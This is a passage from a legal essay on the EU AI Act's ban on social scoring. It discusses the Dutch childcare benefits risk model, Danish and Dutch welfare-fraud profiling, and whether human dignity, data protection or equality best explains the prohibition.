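A parent's expected loss was the chance of being checked, times the chance that the check would find a fault, times the amount Toeslagen would then reclaim. The model affected the chance of being checked. The amount reclaimed depended on the all-or-nothing rule. In the example of the missing €500, that rule made the loss about 24 times as large as a proportionate reduction would have.

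Leysner's case shows how much damage Toeslagen could cause without the model. She received her repayment demand in 2012, before the model's first monthly run. Families in the group investigations could also lose their benefit without a high score, because suspicion of their childcare agency was enough. Officials then made matters worse by refusing payment plans.

The model was still partly to blame. It sent people with low incomes, who were least able to cope with a stopped payment or a large debt, to a department that punished small mistakes severely. An employee who knows that a file has a high risk score may also look harder for a fault. In April 2022, Toeslagen discovered that staff had added the score to assessments in a separate screening process.

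Nobody appears to have published a count of how many recognised victims first came under scrutiny because of the model, so any percentage would be a guess. The evidence indicates that the score influenced who got into trouble, and that the law and the officials determined how serious the consequences were.

This distinction matters under Article 5(1)(c). The score clearly caused the check and the delay, which satisfies the first step of the causal test. It is much less clear that the score "led to" a €10,000 repayment demand after an employee had examined the file and applied the statute. An authority investigating such a system would have a stronger case if it relied on the selection for checks rather than the financial ruin that followed.

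### Would the ban have prevented the scandal?

The best argument that the ban would have helped is that Toeslagen would have had to explain its indicators. It would have struggled to do this in 2013, because it had not approved an impact assessment while the model was running. If a regulator had stopped the model then, fewer poor and foreign parents would have faced checks, and the regulator's questions might have exposed the repayment rule years earlier.

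But the law already forbade much of what Toeslagen did. The AP found breaches of ordinary data protection law, and the government repeated in a December 2021 letter (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2021) that it accepted those conclusions. Yet the report came more than three years after the tip, and the fine came another seventeen months later. A new ban enforced at the same speed would have changed little for parents who could not pay next month's rent.

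Toeslagen could also have complied by removing nationality from the model or by replacing the model with random checks. Random checks would have been fairer, but every parent found to be missing €500 would still have lost the year's benefit. The ban would therefore probably have reduced discrimination in who was checked, but it would not have prevented the scandal. Preventing it would have required a different repayment rule and courts willing to insist on that rule sooner.

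### Welfare-fraud scoring since the scandal

On 18 December 2024, weeks before the ban took effect, the AP asked the public to comment on it, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands* notice. CAIDP Europe, a policy organisation, cited the childcare scandal in its response and asked for an unambiguous ban without loopholes.

Amnesty International Nederland (2024) responded jointly with the digital rights group Bits of Freedom and the Dutch lawyers' committee for human rights, NJCM, one of the claimants against SyRI. (Their submission is dated February 2024, which must be a mistake for 2025.) They objected that the AP had asked for "imaginary" examples when the Netherlands had so many real ones. In their view, any automated risk profile used to look for rule-breakers without a concrete suspicion produces a social score, because it estimates how trustworthy someone is.

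The groups are right that a fraud score can be a social score, though that alone does not make it illegal. They also wanted a high bar for calling the resulting treatment proportionate and a requirement that the deployer prove its system is lawful.

The groups' most ambitious argument concerns data that public bodies share. About 170 municipalities work with the tax authority, benefits agencies and the labour inspectorate in joint anti-fraud projects, and the groups argued that the data used in these projects lose their connection with the context in which an agency collected them. This seems right for water consumption or old debts, but it goes too far as a general rule. A welfare office that checks a claimant's income against tax records also uses another agency's data, and income is what it needs to know. The Commission's question about relevance deals with such cases better.

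The groups also pointed to a gap in the ban. From 2012 to June 2023, the Dutch student finance agency DUO used a risk profile to decide which students to visit at home to check whether they really lived away from their parents. The profile was based on students' type of education and how far they lived from their parents. Amnesty International Nederland found that it discriminated against students by race and by economic and social position. The profile used fixed rules, so it may not have been an AI system. The Commission gives a very similar example of banned scoring in student housing grants, but it assumes that the agency uses AI. Without AI, the same criteria might fall outside the ban, although discrimination law would still apply.

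The AP published a summary of the responses in 2025. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks feedback on AI social scoring prohibition* reports that the respondents, who included public bodies, companies and researchers, doubted whether transparency was enough. They cited research in which people relied too heavily on social scores even when the system was transparent, and they called for independent audits and a way to challenge the outcome. That research is directly relevant to the Dutch model because Toeslagen's main defence was that an employee always made the decision. However, the summary covers only respondents' views, so a welfare office cannot use it to determine which indicators are allowed.

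The Danish dispute concerns a system that was still in use when the complaints began. In 2024, Amnesty International accused Denmark's benefits agency, Udbetaling Danmark, of running a social scoring system that the AI Act should ban. Computer Weekly reports that the agency and its partner ATP supplied redacted documents but refused full access to their code and data. The Danish authority rejected Amnesty's conclusion without explaining why.

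Amnesty objects to the use of travel history, "unusual" living situations and data on relatives. These are less obviously irrelevant than Amnesty suggests, because some benefits require residence in Denmark and others depend on whether a claimant lives alone. The stronger objection is to how the system might use them. A foreign trip can show that someone was out of the country for too long, but it is poor evidence of dishonesty, and a model that treats an extended family under one roof as suspicious may mostly flag immigrants. Without access to the code and data, outsiders cannot tell how the system uses this information.

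Two Green members of the European Parliament, Ohisalo and Søvndal (2024), submitted the parliamentary question about the agency, *Use of artificial intelligence and social scoring by Danish social security authority*. They asked when the ban would apply, whether the agency had properly assessed the system's effects on fundamental rights, and how the Commission would clarify the rules for social services. The secretariat of the Danish parliament's European affairs committee forwarded the Commission's reply to members on 7 March 2025, in Europaudvalget's *Kommissionens svar på spørgsmål stillet af medlem af Europa-Parlamentet Villy Søvndal* (2025).

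By then the Commission had published its guidelines, which address the question about social services with examples but do not classify the Danish system. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen did not classify it in its own guide that October either. The MEPs relied on Article 27 of the Act for the assessment of fundamental rights, but that article sets one of the delayed duties for high-risk systems and does not yet bind Udbetaling Danmark.

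## What human dignity contributes to the ban

Two recitals of the AI Act and the European Commission's guidelines connect the ban with human dignity. Recital 28, which introduces all the bans in Article 5, describes manipulative, exploitative and social control practices as contrary to Union values, and lists respect for human dignity first among those values. Recital 31 makes a weaker claim, that social scoring "may violate the right to dignity and non-discrimination". The guidelines list dignity first among the rights the ban protects, ahead of non-discrimination, data protection, and private and family life.

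Article 5(1)(c) does not contain the word "dignity", so an authority can stop a scoring system without proving that it attacks anyone's dignity. Dignity can matter only where the wording is open to interpretation, as it is with "unrelated", "unjustified" and "disproportionate". EU courts usually interpret such terms by looking at the rule's purpose.

### An inviolable right

Article 1 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights reads: "Human dignity is inviolable. It must be respected and protected." The Charter's official Explanations are not law, but courts use them to interpret it. According to the Explanations, reproduced on the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 1* page, dignity is both a right in itself and the basis of all the others. Nobody may use another Charter right to harm someone's dignity, and the state must respect dignity even where it restricts a right.

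Under Article 52(1) of the Charter, any restriction of a right must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact, and be necessary and proportionate to a public aim or to the protection of other people's rights. A tax office can therefore demand bank records despite the right to data protection. Article 52(1) does not list any rights as exempt, but lawyers generally read Article 1 and the Explanations as ruling out any restriction of dignity. The Italian research centre Eurac Research calls dignity absolute for this reason.

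The right to human dignity allows no exceptions, so it has to be narrow. If every humiliating form or rude official violated it, no administration could function. Deciding what does violate it is difficult, and German lawyers have worked on that question the longest.

### The person as a mere object

In 1956 the German constitutional lawyer Günter Dürig proposed a test that became known as the object formula. Under this test, the state violates dignity when it degrades a human being to an object, a mere means or a replaceable quantity. The idea goes back to Immanuel Kant, who held that one must never treat a person merely as a means. The phrase "replaceable quantity" fits scoring rather well, because two people with the same score are interchangeable to anyone who relies on the score.

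The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 16 July 1969* (1969), known as the Microcensus decision, concerned a Bavarian woman fined 100 marks for refusing to answer a compulsory government survey. The disputed questions covered who had travelled on holiday, where, how, and in what accommodation. The Court held that the state may not treat a person as a mere object, and may not forcibly register and catalogue someone's entire personality even if it makes the data anonymous afterwards. But the Court upheld the survey because holiday trips are conduct in the outside world and the questions did not reach the most private part of life.

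The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983*, known as the Census judgment, dealt with a full population count. The Court worried that authorities could use computers to combine records from different sources into a nearly complete personality profile, while the person had little control over its accuracy or use. It added that people who fear their unusual behaviour is being recorded will avoid it, and may stay away from a demonstration or a citizens' initiative. It concluded that no personal data can be assumed to be insignificant, because their importance depends on what others link them with.

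The Court derived a right to "informational self-determination" from dignity and the right to develop one's personality. Under this right, people in principle decide who may use their data. The state may limit the right for an overriding public interest, through a clear and proportionate law. The Court accepted the census questions on this basis, but it struck down three rules that let officials correct the population registers with census answers or pass the answers, without names, to other authorities. It also indicated that it would have judged the census differently if the state could have linked the answers to other agencies' files, for instance through a single personal identifier.

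A social score that follows someone from the tax office to the housing office comes close to what the Court feared. But neither case was about scoring, and the Court found that both surveys respected dignity. In a 1970 judgment on wiretapping, it also warned that the object formula gives only general guidance, because people are quite often mere objects of the law. The AI Act's recitals on the ban do not cite any of these decisions, so the decisions show what dignity could mean here but not what the drafters intended.

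### Dignity in EU law

The Court of Justice considered dignity as a reason for a ban in *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-36/02* (2004), known as Omega. The company Omega ran a hall in Bonn where players shot at each other with laser guns. In 1994 the police authority prohibited games of "playing at killing" people, with a fine of 10,000 marks for each game. Omega used equipment from a British firm and argued that the order restricted its freedom to buy services from another member state.

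The Court held that EU law protects dignity as a general principle, and that Germany could ban the game even though Britain allowed it. The German court that referred the case had suggested that dignity might make it unnecessary to check whether the ban was necessary, but the Court still checked. The order passed because it covered only shooting at human targets and did not restrict the rest of the laser games (full text in Trüe's *Introduction to EU Law*).

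Omega confirms that dignity can justify banning a business activity even when no player complains of harm. It also shows that a ban based on dignity is still subject to review. However, the Court weighed the burden on the company and did not weigh anyone's dignity against a public benefit.

### Is dignity the real basis of the ban?

The dignity argument for the ban starts with the general citizen score. A person may drink too much, pay late and look after a sick neighbour, and different people see different sides of them. If a landlord, a bank and a school all act on one rating that combines these behaviours, the person has nowhere left to be judged afresh. Recital 31 describes this kind of scoring, based on many data points from many areas of life.

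The ban on social scoring does not require significant harm, unlike the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people in Article 5(1)(a) and (b). Supporters can cite this difference as evidence of dignity's role, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because Recital 28 bases those two bans on dignity as well. Discrimination law and data protection law also apply to people who cannot show any damage.

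In *Human Dignity and Quantified Self*, the public-law scholar di Carpegna Brivio (2026) argues that algorithms sort people into statistical classes and then offer them the opportunities typical of their class. She calls the result a "new medievalism", in which people belong to a category much as they once belonged to an estate, and she sees dignity as the legal answer. She also notes that the Italian constitution of 1947 uses dignity to limit private economic power as well as the state. The German formula was about the state, so the Italian example helps explain why the ban also covers landlords and insurers.

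But her objection applies equally to ordinary credit scores, which the AI Act allows. Either the Act permits many violations of dignity, or sorting people into statistical classes does not violate dignity and something else must separate banned scoring from lawful scoring.

One candidate is the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, under which an organisation must collect personal data for a specified purpose and may not use them in a way incompatible with it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum has developed a related theory, contextual integrity, since 2004. She argues that each area of life has its own norms about who may pass on which information to whom, and that information flows which break these norms violate privacy. For example, patients expect their doctor to share a diagnosis with a specialist but not with their employer. On her theory, a flow that breaks existing norms can still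 be acceptable if it serves the purposes of the area it comes from better than those norms do.

The unrelated-context condition closely resembles these ideas written as a ban. The European Commission expects that scoring with unrelated data will violate data protection law in most cases.

Genicot (2025), in *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era*, also supports the connection between human dignity and the ban. He compares the ban with Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions, and traces that article to a French law of 1978. One reason for the law was GAMIN, a health ministry system that scored young children's risk of disability, partly by their parents' occupation. A high-risk label could lead to compulsory referral to special education, and poor families received the label more often. Genicot argues that no score is "social" in itself, because the same score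 can be lawful in one setting and banned in another.

His view fits the Commission's examples better than the idea of a degrading score does, though some of his sentences went into the guidelines after he sent a draft to the Commission's team in August 2024. But purpose limitation cannot explain the disproportion condition. A landlord who evicts a tenant over two noisy evenings responds disproportionately, yet may be using data collected for managing the building.

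The remaining explanation is equality. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) places the ban under the heading of fair decisions, together with the high-risk rules for education, jobs and essential services. Recital 31 also begins with discriminatory outcomes and the exclusion of certain groups, and mentions dignity only afterwards. The Dutch risk model, which selected poor and foreign parents relatively often, is an obvious example of the inequality at issue.

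Equality also explains only part of the ban. According to the Commission, a practice can breach the ban without discriminating against anyone or excluding a group, and the ban can cover unfair treatment of people whom discrimination law does not protect. For example, an agency could breach it by punishing randomly chosen owners of red bicycles.

Data protection best explains the unrelated-context condition, and equality explains why some scoring systems do so much damage. Dignity is most convincing as a reason for banning the general citizen score outright instead of regulating it. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) describes the bans in Article 5 as an irrebuttable presumption by the legislators that these practices have no lawful beneficial use. A deployer whose system meets all the conditions of a ban cannot escape it by showing that the system saves public money.

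### Can one weigh what is inviolable?

The disproportion condition is hard to reconcile with basing the ban on dignity. It weighs treatment against behaviour, so the same treatment may be illegal after a late library return and legal after a serious fraud. An inviolable right should not depend on such a comparison. The French law professor Ho-Dac (2024) raises a similar objection to all the bans in *Premier décryptage du règlement européen sur l'intelligence artificielle (AI Act)*. Ho-Dac argues that the EU presents the bans as a statement of its values, beginning with dignity and freedom, but attaches conditions and exceptions that undermine the statement and make the bans hard to predict.

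The best reply is that the comparison determines whether a violation has occurred, rather than excusing one. Human rights law already works this way for inhuman punishment. The ban on it has no exceptions, yet the European Court of Human Rights accepted in *Vinter v United Kingdom* (2013) that a grossly disproportionate prison sentence can breach it. Twenty years in prison may be acceptable for murder but inhuman for stealing a coat. Similarly, a landlord who refuses someone a flat because of a few late library books judges the whole person by a trivial fact, while one who refuses because of years of unpaid rent is responding to the person's conduct as a tenant.

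This reply removes the contradiction, but it does not justify the whole condition. The Strasbourg court requires gross disproportion, which it expects to find very rarely, whereas Article 5(1)(c) requires only disproportion. The Commission ties the comparison to the general principle of proportionality, which also governs limits on ordinary rights under Article 52(1). Making someone wait ten extra days for a benefit may be disproportionate to a missed appointment, but it is hard to believe that the delay turns that person into an object.

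It is more plausible that the ban protects both dignity and other rights. Some banned systems attack dignity itself, while many others only infringe data protection, privacy or equality, but to a degree that the legislators refused to tolerate. The German judges drew a similar distinction between cataloguing a personality, which no law can permit, and collecting data, which a proportionate law can permit. Recital 31 is consistent with this reading of the ban, since it claims only that scoring "may" violate dignity.

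### An accurate score that national law authorises

Suppose a national law lets housing offices rank applicants with an AI system that uses their traffic fines and their children's school absences. The system predicts rent arrears accurately, and low-scoring families wait two years longer for a flat.

Under purpose limitation, the main question would be whether the law is necessary and proportionate, because the GDPR allows data to be reused for a new purpose where such a law provides for it. The law would carry less weight under Nissenbaum's theory, because parents who know that the housing office sees school records may pressure a teacher not to report absences, which would harm the school's own work. On the equality account, accuracy does not justify the score if it mostly pushes poor or immigrant families down the list.

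Neither accuracy nor the statute can justify the system if it violates dignity. The German Federal Constitutional Court wrote in 1969 that the state may not violate dignity by any measure, "not even a law". But two kinds of records do not amount to a catalogue of someone's personality, so a court would probably not find a violation. It could still use dignity to interpret "unrelated", and ask whether school absences have any bearing on the applicant as a tenant, instead of accepting that the statute has made them relevant. This argument would become stronger if the legislature added records from more areas of life.

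### A scheme that only gives rewards

A city could use AI to score residents on volunteering, recycling and paying on time, and give those with high scores cheaper swimming and quicker appointments at the town hall. Nobody loses anything they had before. China's planning agency has told cities to use personal scores only in this way.

Under the guidelines, rewarding some people can still count as treating the rest unfavourably. Equality explains this most directly, and it also suggests that the scheme becomes serious when its rewards leave other residents noticeably worse off. A discount on swimming for high scorers barely affects anyone else, but if there are forty passport appointments a day and the best scorers take thirty, everyone else waits longer.

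For data protection, it makes little difference whether the city uses recycling data to reward or to punish, because both uses must be connected to the purpose for which the city collected the data.

It is unclear whether the scheme violates human dignity. A discount degrades nobody, and a small programme based on pool visits would be harmless. The Census judgment raises a different concern, that people who know they are being watched begin to conform. Residents may conform to earn points just as they would to avoid a fine, especially if the city monitors many parts of their lives. A regulator concerned with dignity would therefore consider how much the city monitors as well as what it gives away. The monitoring alone would not make the scheme illegal, however.

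### A scheme that people agree to

Finally, a landlord might offer a lower deposit to applicants who let an AI system read their social media, bank statements and phone location. Those who refuse would have to pay three months' rent in advance.

Article 5(1)(c) has no exception for consent, and the guidelines on social scoring do not discuss one. By contrast, explicit consent can permit an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, and consent can also permit the use of data for a new purpose, if it is freely given. If the ban were only a stricter form of data protection, one would expect a similar exception. Its absence is one of the better arguments that the ban protects more than personal data.

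On the equality account, one applicant's agreement cannot justify the practice, because that agreement affects the other applicants. Once most applicants have opened their accounts to a landlord, the landlord may assume that anyone who refuses has something to hide. People with little money are also the least free to refuse, since they cannot pay the higher deposit.

The dignity account seems to lead to the same result, and Omega appears to support it. The players in Bonn had all chosen to play, and the German court held that entertainment cannot justify waiving a principle as basic as dignity. But the court was interpreting German law. The Court of Justice accepted that Germany could protect dignity in this way and did not make this a rule for the whole EU. A lawyer for the landlord could also draw on the German principle of informational self-determination, which gives people the authority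 to decide about their own data, to argue that respecting applicants means respecting their choice.

The applicant's choice should matter less here than that lawyer would like. Applicants need somewhere to live, so they are less free to refuse than people paying for an evening's entertainment, and the absence of an exception in the article should weigh more than a general appeal to autonomy. Consent can still be relevant to the facts. A driver on a telematics tariff generates the data for the insurance itself, so the data and the premium belong to the same context. The applicant's old holiday photographs come from a different context, even if the applicant signed the landlord's form.
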